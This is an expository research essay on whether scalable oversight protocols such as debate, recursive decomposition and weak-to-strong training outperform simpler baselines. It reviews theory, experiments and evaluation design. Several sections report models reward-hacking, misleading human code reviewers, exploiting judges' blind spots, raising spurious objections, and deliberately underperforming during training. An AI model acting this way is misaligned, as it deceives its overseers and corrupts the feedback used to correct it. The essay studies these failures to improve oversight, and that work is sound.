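# Do Scalable Oversight Protocols Beat Simple Baselines at Today's Scales?

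## The supervision problem, the protocols and the simple alternatives

Scalable oversight is the branch of AI safety research on supervising AI systems whose work the supervisor cannot fully check unaided, whether for lack of time or lack of ability. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) described the problem as a lack of time. Developers would like to reward a system according to what a person would think of its work after a few hours of close inspection, but they don't have those hours for every training example, so they reward a quicker measure that tracks the real goal imperfectly. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) focused on ability, defining the problem as supervising systems that may outperform us "on most skills relevant to the task at hand".

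We will use one example throughout. A coding model has written a 4,000-line billing program. The program runs and reads well, but it double-charges any customer who cancels on 29 February. A reviewer who has been reading code since morning must accept or reject it.

This situation is now common. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026), Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) found that when a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their output with AI, the load on each code reviewer doubled too. Automated review soon covered more changes than human review did, and human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment. The rate at which engineers later reverted changes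 stayed flat, so it showed no harm from the lighter review, but it could easily miss a fault that appears one day in four years. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found no recorded review for 61% of AI-written pull requests (proposed code changes) in popular public code repositories, though some maintainers may have read them without recording it.

### How feedback becomes a training signal

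In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task. Each attempt needs a numerical score, called the reward, which the training algorithm uses to adjust the model so that high-scoring kinds of attempt become more likely. The key issue for supervision is where the score comes from.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a sample of a model's outputs, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those ratings. The reward model then scores the outputs that nobody reads. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) explain in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* that this is done because training takes far too many outputs for a person to comment on each one.

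Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) replaces the human rater with an AI judge. This is cheaper, but *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) points out that cheap judges are less accurate than expensive oversight and typically weaker than the systems they oversee.

Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses an automatic check that runs code against a set of tests, or compares a final answer with a known one, and usually returns 1 or 0. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that this works only where a check can establish correctness objectively, and that even there the reward usually captures a narrow part of quality. For example, the billing program gets a 1 if it passes the tests, even if none of them covers 29 February.

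All three methods raise the score, which is only as reliable as whatever produces it. Approval and correctness rise together as long as the reviewer can tell correct programs from faulty ones. But if the reviewer can't detect a well-hidden bug, the faulty program scores as high as a correct one, and may score higher if it is tidier. Training then favours whatever looks right. This is called reward hacking, where a model learns to score well by exploiting errors in the reward. It is called judge hacking when the reward is a judge's verdict.

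In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) reproduced the tired reviewer's situation almost exactly. They found that student programmers checking code mostly wrote a couple of simple tests. To imitate this habit, they trained a model with a reward for passing the two simplest tests for each task. Reviewers with ten minutes per program approved the trained model's work more often, although it was barely more correct, and the share of wrong programs they approved rose by 18 percentage points. The trained model's programs were also harder to read. The models were small, at about seven billion parameters, so the figures may not hold for newer models. But the same effect can occur whenever a reward misses some errors and the model is trained enough to exploit them.

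### Three protocols

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, sorted tasks by the available training signal. Go has an algorithmic signal, because the rules determine who won. Driving has a human signal, because people can recognize good driving when they see it. Designing a transit system has neither, because no single person can understand enough of the problem to judge the result. Scalable oversight protocols are meant to provide a signal for tasks of this last kind. A protocol here is a fixed procedure that specifies who produces what, who sees it and who decides.

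Debate sets two AI players against each other in front of a judge, who is usually weaker than they are. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a zero-sum version in which both players see a question and state their answers, then take turns making short statements until the judge picks a winner. The form that suits the billing program is proposer-critic debate, in which one model writes the program and defends it while another criticises it. The critic might point to the line that calculates the cancellation date and supply 29 February as an input. The reviewer then has one line and one date to check. The paper compares the judge to a novice watching two Go masters. The novice cannot judge a single move but can count the score at the end of the game. Debate depends on the paper's central claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. If the critic can invent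 a bug that the proposer cannot quickly disprove to a tired reviewer, the reviewer may be worse off than with no critic.

Recursive decomposition splits a task repeatedly until each part is small enough for the supervisor to check. In iterated amplification, the form that Christiano and colleagues proposed, a person breaks a hard question into subquestions, copies of the current model answer them, and the person combines the answers. The model then learns to produce the combined answer in one step, which makes it a better helper for the next round. Recursive reward modelling, proposed by Leike and colleagues, applies the same idea to grading. Models that have learned simpler tasks help the person evaluate a model that is learning a harder one. For the billing program, the reviewer might ask separately whether it computes dates correctly, whether it charges each account once, and whether cancelling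 stops the next charge. The split has to be complete, because the model under training can get anything the questions don't cover wrong without being penalised. The questions may also miss a bug that arises only when two sound parts interact. Leike and colleagues also left open whether small mistakes by the helpers grow into larger ones further up.

In weak-to-strong training, developers train a stronger model on a weaker supervisor's labels, mistakes included, and hope that the student will do better than its teacher. The supervisor gets no help. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this with models standing in for people. They trained a small model on correct labels, had it label fresh examples, and trained a large model on those labels. In the running example, the reviewer's past decisions on thousands of programs, including the bad approvals,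 become training data for a stronger model that will grade programs from then on. Burns and colleagues argue that a model able to write complicated code probably already represents internally whether code does what the user wanted, so the labels need only draw that knowledge out. The grader could then catch the bug that the reviewer misses. But it could also learn to imitate the reviewer's mistakes. It may average them away if they are scattered, but if the reviewer never checks dates, it may learn that dates do not matter.

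### The simple alternatives

Each of these protocols has to beat something plainer, and for the billing program there are five obvious candidates.

In direct human labelling, the reviewer reads the program and decides. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) lists the usual drawbacks, which are that people are expensive and that developers tend to collect labels in advance, so the labels describe the behaviour of an older version of the model. But spending more also improves direct labelling. The money for a debate might instead pay for a second reviewer, or for the same reviewer to look again after a night's rest.

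A model can grade the program directly, from the task description and the code alone. This alternative has the best-documented record of everyday use. Trębacz reports in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* that OpenAI runs an AI reviewer on every internal pull request, with 80% positive reactions from developers and a new worry that they will rely on it too heavily. Trębacz presents this as scalable oversight in practice, and it is in the broad sense of the term, but its structure is that of a single model grader, the baseline a more elaborate protocol has to improve on.

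The model that wrote the program can also explain and defend it, with nobody arguing the other side. Researchers call this consultancy. In many experiments, they assign the consultant an answer, which is wrong half the time. In open consultancy, the consultant argues for the answer it chose itself. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested both kinds. Open consultancy is closer to a reviewer's ordinary work, where the coding assistant that wrote the program also explains why it is fine.

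The reviewer can instead defer to the model and accept the program because the model is usually right. If 95% of the model's programs are correct, a reviewer who approves everything gives the right verdict 95% of the time without checking anything, and a tired reviewer who rejects programs on a hunch may well do worse. But a reviewer who always defers misses every bug, including the one in the billing program.

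Finally, an automatic test can decide. Good tests, where they exist, are cheap and not subject to fatigue, but they don't check for anything their author did not foresee.

### Judging one answer and training a model

A protocol can help a reviewer judge a particular program better, or it can supply the reward over a long training run so that the model learns to write better programs. Researchers often measure success at judging and hope that it carries over to training. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues acknowledge that they measure judging as a proxy for usefulness in training, and Elasky and colleagues treat the value of rebuttals during training as out of scope.

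Using debate to reach verdicts requires a debate on every program that needs one, while using it for training requires debates only until training ends. Irving and colleagues observe that a model trained through debate can simply give its answer when people use it.

Training is also a harsher test of the judge. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) describes one training step. The model writes a solution, the same model acting as critic attacks it, and a weaker judge votes eight times. If six votes favour the solution, its writer receives a reward of 0.75 and the critic receives 0.25, and both rewards are used to update the shared model. After many such steps, training has shaped the solutions and criticisms around the judge's weaknesses. A judge that correctly judges nine in ten of today's programs may therefore do far worse on the programs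 the model writes at the end of the run.

Even a judge that resists such pressure can provide a poor training signal. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved that a perfectly accurate reward model, meaning one that ranks every pair of outputs correctly, can train a language model more slowly than a much less accurate one. Learning speed also depends on how far apart the scores are for the outputs the model is likely to produce (the reward variance). Suppose a grader gives dreadful programs very low scores and all decent programs nearly the same score, with the better ones slightly higher. It ranks every pair correctly, but a model that already writes only decent programs will learn almost nothing from it, because all its attempts score nearly the same. The paper also shows that the time needed for a given improvement grows at least as fast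 as the inverse cube root of the variance, so a thousandfold drop in variance raises the minimum time about tenfold. In the limiting case, a judge that always defers may be right 95% of the time, but the model learns nothing from it because every attempt gets the same reward.

A protocol can also succeed in training a model while failing to produce verdicts people can rely on. In a debate-training experiment by Wells and colleagues, which Kenton, Janzer and colleagues discuss, the model's solutions became more accurate even as the critic learned to fool the judge with spurious objections.

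### What a fair contest would decide

The question is which procedure gives better labels or better trained models on the same budget, using the models available in 2026. The budgets need to match because a protocol always uses more resources than a single glance at the answer. A debate over the billing program needs a critic, perhaps a rebuttal, and a judge with time to read both. The simple alternative should get the same budget, which could go toward a larger grader or several independent opinions.

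In computer science, a method has an asymptotic advantage over another if it gains on it as problems grow and eventually overtakes it, even if only on very large problems. A constant-factor overhead multiplies a method's work by the same amount at every problem size. Suppose one method takes n² steps on a problem of size n and another takes 1,000n. The second is ten times slower at size 100, ties with the first at size 1,000, and is ten times faster at size 10,000. The size at which they tie is called the crossover point. For example, the Schönhage–Strassen method for multiplying whole numbers overtakes older methods only when the numbers have somewhere between 10,000 and 100,000 digits.

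In oversight, the difficulty of the task and the gap in ability between model and supervisor matter in the way that a program's size matters to a code reviewer. The theoretical case for debate and decomposition concerns very hard tasks and very capable models. A reviewer should just read a forty-line script, but cannot read four million lines and will need some kind of help. The four-thousand-line billing program lies somewhere in between, as does much of the work that people now hand to AI.

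Bodkin and colleagues found no documented case of a frontier AI developer using such protocols in production. This is what we would expect if the simple alternatives are still the better choice today, but we would equally expect it if developers had not yet tried the protocols, or had tried them without saying so. Experiments therefore have to show which side of the crossover today's work falls on.

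## What the theory guarantees and which costs it leaves out

The reason to expect a crossover comes mostly from complexity theory, the branch of computer science that sorts problems by the time or memory needed to solve them. The time or memory needed is polynomial if it grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's length n, such as n², and exponential if it grows like 2ⁿ. At n = 100, n² is 10,000 and 2ⁿ has 31 digits, so polynomial roughly means feasible.

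### What a perfect debate can decide

Irving and colleagues modeled the human judge as a polynomial-time program and asked which problems it could decide with different kinds of help. Alone, it can decide problems in the class P. If a model gives it an answer with supporting evidence, it can also decide problems in NP, whose solutions are quick to check, as a completed sudoku is. If a second model may attack the evidence, the judge can decide problems in a still higher class, and each further round of argument raises the class by another level. With a polynomial number of rounds and perfect play on both sides, the judge can decide any problem in PSPACE.

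PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is finding perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of turns. A program can try every line of play one at a time and reuse the same memory for each, but there are exponentially many lines. Nearly all computer scientists believe PSPACE is much larger than NP, though nobody has proved it.

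Irving and colleagues use the counting of primes to show how a weak judge can manage such a problem. Suppose Alice says that there are 78,500 primes below one million, when there are really 78,498. She must also say how many lie in each half of the range. These two figures have to add up to 78,500, so at least one is wrong, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half in the same way, and after 20 rounds they are arguing about whether a single number is prime, so the judge has to do only 20 additions and one primality test.

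The proof assumes players who always find the best move, however much computation that takes, and a judge who gets the last step right. Irving and colleagues call the complexity results analogies and don't expect practical machine learning to reach all of PSPACE. They conclude that supervision need not be the bottleneck, at least in theory.

Christiano and colleagues make a looser promise for iterated amplification: if all goes well, the trained model approximates an exponentially large team of copies of the person. If every question splits into ten, six levels of splitting produce a million small questions, but the person handles only one split at a time. The promise depends on several copies of the model working together being able to beat one copy working alone, and on training that covers the subquestions as well as the questions of interest. Their experiments used five toy problems,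 such as finding the distance between two points in a network. A hand-written program did the splitting, so the experiments did not test whether people can split real tasks this way. Amplification needed tens of thousands of example splits, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers, but amplification used about twice as much computation per question.

### How much the judge has to read

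Even when a judge's work is polynomial, the judge may still have far too much to read. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) therefore introduces debate query complexity, the minimum number of bits a judge must read to always reach the right verdict when the honest player plays perfectly.

Their main tool is cross-examination. It starts from a circuit, a network of logic gates that each take two bits and output one. An AND gate, for example, outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1. Alice claims that the whole circuit outputs 0 on some question, and Bob claims that it outputs 1. They proceed as follows:

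1. Alice writes down the output of every gate.
2. Bob accepts this, or names one gate whose output does not follow from its inputs. If Alice's own record ends in a 1, Bob names the final gate.
3. The judge reads the gate's number, then Alice's value for that gate and the values of its two inputs.
4. If the values break the gate's rule, or the final gate shows a 1, Bob wins. Otherwise Alice wins.

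If Alice's final answer is false, at least one gate must be wrong, because correct gates would have produced the true answer. Bob can therefore always point to a wrong gate if Alice lies, and has none to point to if she is honest. Naming one of s gates takes log₂(s) bits and checking it takes three more, so the judge reads at most log₂(s) + 3 bits.

A judge could also skip the debate and work the answer out from the question. A circuit of s two-input gates can depend on at most s + 1 bits of the question, which gives a simple baseline:

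| Gates in the circuit | Bits Alice writes | Bits the judge reads in the debate | Most bits a judge working alone would read |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| 8 | 8 | 6 | 9 |
| 1,024 | 1,024 | 13 | 1,025 |
| 1,048,576 | 1,048,576 | 23 | 1,048,577 |

Doubling the computation adds one bit to what the judge reads, so the advantage of debate grows with the size of the computation. With four gates, debate saves the judge no reading, and with eight it saves at most three bits. With about a million gates, the judge reads 23 bits of a million-bit record.

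Brown-Cohen and colleagues extend this to every question that a polynomial-length debate can decide. The players hold the ordinary debate, then Alice writes out the steps of the judge's computation and Bob points to one of them. The amount the judge has to read then grows only with the logarithm of the question's length. No protocol can do much better, because a judge has to read at least log₂(n) bits whenever the answer depends on all n bits of the question.

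A person reviewing code, however, checks claims about lines of code rather than gates. In the billing program, a step might be the claim that a certain line, given a cancellation on 29 February, returns 29 March as the next charge date. The reviewer has to check only one such claim, but must understand the line to do so, which could take a minute or an hour.

### What the count leaves out

The bound leaves out the players' computation, the length of the transcript, the training needed to reach near-optimal play, and the judge's mistakes.

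Alice still has to write the million values, and debate query complexity doesn't limit the transcript's length. Bob has to redo the computation to find a wrong gate, so the two players together do about twice the work of computing the answer. That extra work is modest, but in the general theorem the players have unlimited computing power, and the honest one may need exponential time. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether the logarithmic count still holds when the players have realistic limits, and whether it holds in debates between actual language models.

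The cost of training is harder to estimate. If Bob fails to find the incorrect gate, the judge approves a false answer with no sign of the error, so the guarantee applies only once training has produced a Bob who rarely misses such gates. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) adds the condition that the model must not deliberately underperform during training. If the model withholds its best objections, training may never bring it close to the play that the theorem describes.

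### When the honest player cannot find the flaw

Limits on the players' computing power can also let a dishonest player win. In the obfuscated-arguments problem, the dishonest player splits an easy question into hard pieces, so that everyone knows there is a mistake somewhere but nobody can find it.

The standard example, again about primes, uses a product of two primes that is too large for either player to factor. A fast test shows that the number is not prime but does not reveal its factors. Alice nevertheless claims that it is prime, divides the smaller numbers into ten ranges, and says that none contains a factor. Bob knows that Alice is lying, but he can't tell which range contains a factor without factoring the number. If he guesses wrong, the debate moves to a range where Alice is telling the truth, and she wins. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation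 with Prover-Estimator Debate*, note that such arguments arose naturally in experiments that Beth Barnes reported in 2020, so the problem isn't confined to number theory. In the billing program, the year's charges might fail to match the ledger even though every function looks correct when read alone.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) offers one reply, a debate protocol designed so that the honest player needs only polynomial time even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. One debater, Alice, must write out a complete argument in steps that a person could check, and the other, Bob, points to one step. Because the whole argument is written out, Alice can't fall back on hard subquestions. The number of human judgements stays constant as the argument gets longer.

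Human judgements vary, so the protocol has Alice predict them. In the paper's example, Alice is a model reviewing the research on caffeine and learning, and she leaves out a study because it has a clear methodological flaw. She must say how likely a human rater is to agree, perhaps 75%. If Bob objects, the question goes to human raters, and Alice wins if the share who agree is close enough to 75%.

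The guarantee holds only if there is a complete argument that people could check given enough time, and such an argument may not exist for some things that very capable systems work out. The players must also predict human judgement very accurately. Finally, small shifts in human judgement must not add up to a large shift in the conclusion. The paper measures this with a number K. If the chance of a "yes" on each question shifts by at most some amount, the chance of a "yes" at the end can shift by at most K times that amount. The number of human judgements needed grows with K², and K can be as large as the number of steps, in which case the saving in human judgements disappears.

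A constant number of human answers can still be large. The protocol printed in the paper has the judge collect 192d² log 100 human answers about the disputed step, where d is 150K rounded up. With K = 1, that is about 20 million answers. Proofs of this kind seldom aim for small constants, and the computer-checked version uses different ones, so 20 million is not an estimate of what a practical version would need. But the theorem alone gives no reason to expect the protocol to save human effort on a 4,000-line program. The 2023 design by Brown-Cohen and colleagues also keeps the debate running after training, without human raters, and trusts an answer only if Bob raises no objection. Irving and colleagues had expected to drop the debate after training, which would avoid this extra computation.

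The other reply, prover-estimator debate, keeps the recursive splitting but no longer requires Bob to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, splits the claim into subclaims, and Bob, the estimator, says how likely each is to be true. Alice then picks one estimate and says whether it is too high or too low, and the debate moves on to that subclaim. Alice's reward depends on how far off Bob's estimate was. Suppose one of ten subclaims is false, neither player knows which, and Bob gives each a 10% chance of being false. Whichever one Alice picks is probably true, so Bob is off by only ten percentage points. If Alice splits that subclaim the same way, he is off by only about one point, so she earns almost nothing by hiding the flaw.

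Brown-Cohen and colleagues need two assumptions to show that an honest Alice can still win. The model must be able to answer every subclaim in the argument correctly (provability), and the argument must be stable. An argument is stable if, when each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of being wrong, where ρ is a modest number. Their example is the claim that most studies find a drug effective. If two thirds of studies do, a sixth of all studies would have to be miscounted before the majority was lost, so ρ is 4. The claim that a program is correct because each of its 200 functions is correct is much less stable. If exactly one function is wrong and nobody knows which, each has only a 0.5% chance of being wrong, yet the conclusion is certainly false, so ρ is 200. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that Alice should support code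 with enough tests to make it probably correct even if Bob doubts any one of them.

To protect the judge from false claims, the protocol also rejects true claims that have only unstable arguments, because it can't distinguish those arguments from obfuscated ones. The computation grows with 2³𐞥, where q is the number of subclaims in each split, so splitting into ten multiplies it by about a billion. In the theory q is fixed, so this factor doesn't change how the computation grows with the length of the problem. But the protocol saves work over writing out the full argument only when ρ is much smaller than q. That favours splitting into many subclaims, which greatly increases the exponential factor. The first version of the proof contained an error in the definition of stability, which three authors who joined later found and corrected.

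A second player may not always be necessary. The 2023 paper uses competing players because the classic theorems about checking a single untrusted prover fail when the computation depends on human judgement. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) extends single-prover methods to such computations, so debate has a simpler alternative even in theory.

### When the judge is wrong in a predictable way

All the bounds so far rely on the judge reading the final step correctly, or at least without a consistent bias. Random mistakes do limited damage because the judge can reread the step. If each reading has an independent 10% chance of being wrong, a majority of five readings is wrong less than 1% of the time. But a reviewer who believes that every year has 365 days will misread the 29 February step all five times.

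Debate makes such mistakes more dangerous because the debaters choose what the judge looks at. Suppose an argument has 1,000 checkable steps, each with an independent 0.1% chance of being one the judge always misreads. On a step chosen at random, the judge is right 99.9% of the time. But the chance that the judge misreads none of the 1,000 steps is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. A dishonest debater who can recognise the steps the judge misreads therefore has about a 63% chance of finding at least one. A dishonest critic can then attack that step even though it is sound, and the judge will agree. A dishonest proposer has a slightly harder task, because a false value at that step must also change the final answer.

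An argument of 10,000 steps almost certainly contains one that the judge would misread. To keep that risk at 1% for an argument of 1,000 steps, the judge could misread only about one step in 100,000. As the argument gets longer, the amount the judge must read grows logarithmically, but the number of places where a debater could exploit a mistake grows in proportion to the length. So the large problems on which debate should have its biggest advantage also demand the most reliable judge.

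Konstantinos Voudouris, a cognitive scientist at the UK AI Security Institute, makes the same point about steering in the talk *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?* (2026), sketching an analysis in which debaters aim their arguments at the judge's blind spots. In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues list biased judgement and limited expertise among five bottlenecks in human supervision, and argue that researchers have barely studied the psychology of the judgements that alignment training depends on. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) notes that even trained judges are prone to anchoring (leaning too heavily on the first figure they hear), hindsight bias and errors in statistical reasoning.

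One proposed repair assumes that the judge is wrong on at most a small fraction ε of questions, without saying which. The post *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, also from the Institute, lets Bob overwrite the judge's answers on up to that fraction of questions. If the players have unlimited computing power, Alice can then win only with an argument that holds up under any set of errors within that limit. However, the fraction depends on which questions are counted. A reviewer may be wrong on one in 1,000 of the questions that come up in ordinary work, but trained debaters could learn to ask almost only questions of that kind. A commenter objected that nobody can measure ε on questions without known answers, and that Bob might overwrite every answer relevant to the dispute while staying under the limit. The replies suggest spending more on expert answers to a sample of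 questions, or raising ε until the protocol stops being useful and then lowering it slightly. The second option would set ε by what keeps the protocol useful rather than by how often judges are wrong.

Irving and colleagues had suggested a majority vote of several judges, and Voudouris proposes juries as a partial remedy. Juries help when the jurors make different mistakes. If three jurors each have an independent 10% chance of being wrong, their majority is wrong 2.8% of the time. But if a debater finds a question on which each juror has a 60% chance of being wrong, a majority of three is wrong 65% of the time and a majority of nine 73% of the time, so adding jurors makes the verdict worse. Voudouris describes this problem when he says that juries can amplify a shared bias.

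Juries of AI judges face the same problem. *SLMJury* (2026) tested how well panels of small language models judge whether answers are correct, and found that the best models shared most of their mistakes. The best three-model jury was right 89.61% of the time, compared with 89.55% for the best single model, and needed three times as many model runs.

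## Setting up a fair comparison

The three-model jury did not seem worth the extra runs, but readers could judge this only because its testers also reported the best single model's score and the number of runs. Many claims about oversight protocols lack one of those figures. A comparison also requires choosing a task, a baseline, a metric and a way to match the resources each method uses, and each choice can affect whether the protocol appears to beat the baseline.

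### The task

Researchers can score a judge only on questions with known answers, although oversight matters most where nobody knows the answer. Most experiments therefore use maths, code or reading comprehension, and hide the answers from the judge. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, for example, trained on competition-style maths problems and used the reference answers only to measure the results. They caution that on subjective tasks a judge may find it much harder to tell a persuasive argument from a sound one.

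The task also has to be hard for the judge. If a judge working alone is right 97% of the time, no protocol can add more than three percentage points, and random variation can easily hide a difference that small. Elasky and colleagues found that most of the benchmarks they surveyed were either saturated in this way or had unreliable labels. Bad labels especially penalize critics, because a critic who finds a real bug that the benchmark's tests miss is marked wrong. On BigCodeBench, a set of programming tasks, the debate transcripts revealed mismatches between specifications and tests. Some researchers make an easy task hard again by limiting how long the model may think, but the result then applies to a weakened model.

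The judge must also be at a disadvantage to the players, and hiding evidence is one way to arrange this. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), the debaters could read a science-fiction story and the judge could not. Hiding the text creates a wide gap even between equally able models. But a judge without the story can do little better than guess, so almost any source of accurate quotations would help. According to Elasky and colleagues, debate's advantage weakens when the judge can see the passage, which suggests that some of the gain came from supplying evidence rather than from better checking. An experiment with hidden evidence should therefore also report how the judge does with the full text.

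The reviewer of the billing program has all 4,000 lines, so the evidence is visible. With visible evidence, the gap between the judge and the debaters has to come from ability. Researchers usually pair a weaker judge with stronger debaters, and they can also give the debaters a tool that the judge lacks, such as a calculator. Hidden evidence also occurs in practice, since the reviewer of a four-million-line program depends on what others choose to quote.

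Most of this work uses models as judges in place of people. The sandwiching design, which Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021 and Bowman and colleagues formalised, tests people directly. Researchers choose a task where the model is more capable than non-experts but experts can still judge the result, so the model sits between the two groups. The non-experts do the task with help from the model but not from the experts, who then score the non-experts' work. The protocol succeeds if the non-experts match the experts. For the billing program, junior reviewers might use a critic model, and senior engineers who know the date library would grade the juniors' verdicts.

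Sandwiching works on tasks that have no automatic check, but expert time is expensive, and experts who outperform the model get harder to find as models improve. Sandwiching also needs two reference scores, one for the non-experts alone and one for the model alone. If the non-experts with help do no better than the model alone, they may only have learned to defer to it.

### The baseline

Many debate experiments use consultancy with an assigned answer as the baseline, which is easy to beat. In a debate between two answers, the judge always hears a case for the right one. In assigned consultancy, the judge hears that case only half the time, so a judge who always believes the consultant will score 50%, no better than chance. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) found in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* that an untrained GPT-4 Turbo judge agreed with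 the consultant 72% of the time. They retrained the judge to remove this bias and make consultancy a stronger baseline.

Roger (2024), in *Open consultancy*, proposed training a model to choose an answer and argue for it, with the judge's confidence in that answer as the reward. After training, developers take the model's choice as the final answer without asking the judge. Roger argues that if the best case for the correct answer is more convincing than the best case for the wrong one, a model trained only to convince will argue for the correct answer, even if it would otherwise mislead.

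Roger also shows how open consultancy could beat debate. In the example, true arguments are more convincing by 0.2 on average, but the judge's reaction to each argument varies unpredictably with a standard deviation of 1. A judge comparing two arguments in a debate then picks the right one only about 56% of the time. A consultant that can't predict the variation does best by always arguing for the side that is more convincing on average, so it is always right. The calculation assumes that putting two arguments side by side doesn't change how convincing either one is, which removes the main reason for holding a debate. Roger calls the assumptions somewhat unrealistic.

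A commenter objected that the truth is not inherently more convincing when only one side speaks. A skilled consultant could write a plausible proof that √3 is rational and another that it is irrational, and a non-expert might accept either alone. If the two cases are equally convincing, a deceptive open consultant can be wrong every time, whereas assigned consultancy would still be right half the time. Roger replied that only experiments can show on which tasks this matters.

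A debate researcher gave a different reason for assigning answers. If a model chooses its own answer and is right 90% of the time, the judge can score 90% by deferring, which leaves little room to see what debate adds. Assigning answers starts every procedure at 50%, so any difference is easier to detect. This is a good reason to assign answers when studying how debate works, but it doesn't help a developer choose between procedures, because nobody would tell a coding assistant to defend a program it rates as broken.

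There are also two ways to score open consultancy. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues counted the judge's verdict, because they wanted to know what feedback the consultant would get in training. Roger would count the consultant's own answer. With a weak judge and a strong consultant, the two scores can be far apart.

Other baselines isolate different parts of what a debate provides:

| Baseline | What the judge gets | What debate's lead over it measures |
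|---|---|---|
| Direct judging | The question and the proposed answer | The value of all the arguments |
| Open consultancy | The answer and its author's defence of it | The value of a critic |
| Two consultants | Separate cases for two rival answers | The value of the debaters' replies to each other |
| Majority voting | The question and answer, judged several times | Whether arguments help more than repeated judging |
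| Extra thinking | An answer that the model worked on for longer | Whether criticism helps more than further work on the answer |
| Deference | Nothing, because the model's answer stands | Whether supervision improves on trust |

Every comparison should include direct judging, because a judge can do worse after hearing one-sided advocacy than after hearing no argument at all. Papers use different names for direct judging. Elasky and colleagues call it "openings-only consultancy" and use "direct QA" to mean that the judge model solves the problem itself.

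The two-consultant baseline has already changed the interpretation of one result. Arnesen and colleagues describe two versions of this baseline. In ensembled consultancy, the judge scores a case for each answer separately, and the researchers average the scores. In double consultancy, the judge reads both cases together, but neither consultant has seen the other's. The same New York University team had used both versions in a preliminary update earlier in 2024, alongside debates in which each side gave one speech about a story the judge could not read. Across 16 debaters of varying skill, judges were more accurate when the debaters were better, as debate's supporters would predict.

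But double consultancy was as accurate as debate overall, and its accuracy rose with the speakers' skill in nearly the same way. Debate did beat ensembled consultancy. The benefit therefore seemed to come from reading two cases side by side, whether or not the speakers opposed each other. This didn't surprise the team, since debaters who speak only once can't answer each other, and they expected any benefit from opposition to appear in longer debates. With two speeches a side, double consultancy still closed most of the gap between debate and ordinary consultancy, but judge accuracy now rose with the debaters' skill and not with the consultants'. Without the double consultancy baseline, the team could have credited the first result to debate.

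In majority voting, the extra money pays for repeated responses to the same question. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues cite work by Huang and others showing that, on reasoning problems, debate among models did no better than a majority vote over the same number of responses. In that work, models discussed a problem to improve their own answers, with no weaker judge, so it doesn't settle the question for oversight. Votes can be taken over a judge's verdicts or over the answers themselves. A judge can be asked for eight verdicts on the billing program, but a vote between eight different 4,000-line programs wouldn't work because no two will match. Voting over answers suits tasks that end in a number or a short phrase.

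Deference takes the least effort of any baseline and can be the hardest to beat on accuracy. If the model is right 92% of the time and a debate judge is right 88% of the time, debate produces worse final answers than deference. Deference can't serve as a reward for training, though.

### The metric

Four counts describe a judge's record. True positives (TP) are correct answers that the judge approves, and true negatives (TN) are wrong answers that the judge rejects. False positives (FP) are wrong answers approved, and false negatives (FN) are correct answers rejected. The usual metrics combine them as follows:

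- Accuracy = (TP + TN) / (TP + TN + FP + FN)
- F1 for correct answers = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)
- F1 for wrong answers = 2TN / (2TN + FP + FN)
- Macro-F1 = the average of the two F1 scores
- Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

MCC runs from −1 to 1 and is 0 when the verdicts have no relation to the truth. The table shows the metrics for four judges, who each see 100 answers.

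| Judge | Correct answers | TP, FN, FP, TN | Accuracy | Macro-F1 | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses, approving 50% | 50 | 25, 25, 25, 25 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Guesses, approving 90% | 50 | 45, 5, 45, 5 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Approves everything | 95 | 95, 0, 5, 0 | 0.95 | 0.49 | 0 by convention |
| Checks, with some mistakes | 95 | 89, 6, 1, 4 | 0.93 | 0.75 | 0.54 |

The first two judges don't know which answers are correct, and both have an accuracy of 0.50 and an MCC of 0. But macro-F1 is about ten points higher for the judge who approves half the answers. This matters because judges tend to approve more often when they hear a one-sided defence. If a critic only cancels that tendency, macro-F1 can rise even though the judge is no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

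Accuracy fails in the opposite way. The third judge approves every answer but scores higher on accuracy than the fourth, who catches four of the five faulty answers. Elasky and colleagues chose macro-F1 because accuracy rewards judges who default to one verdict.

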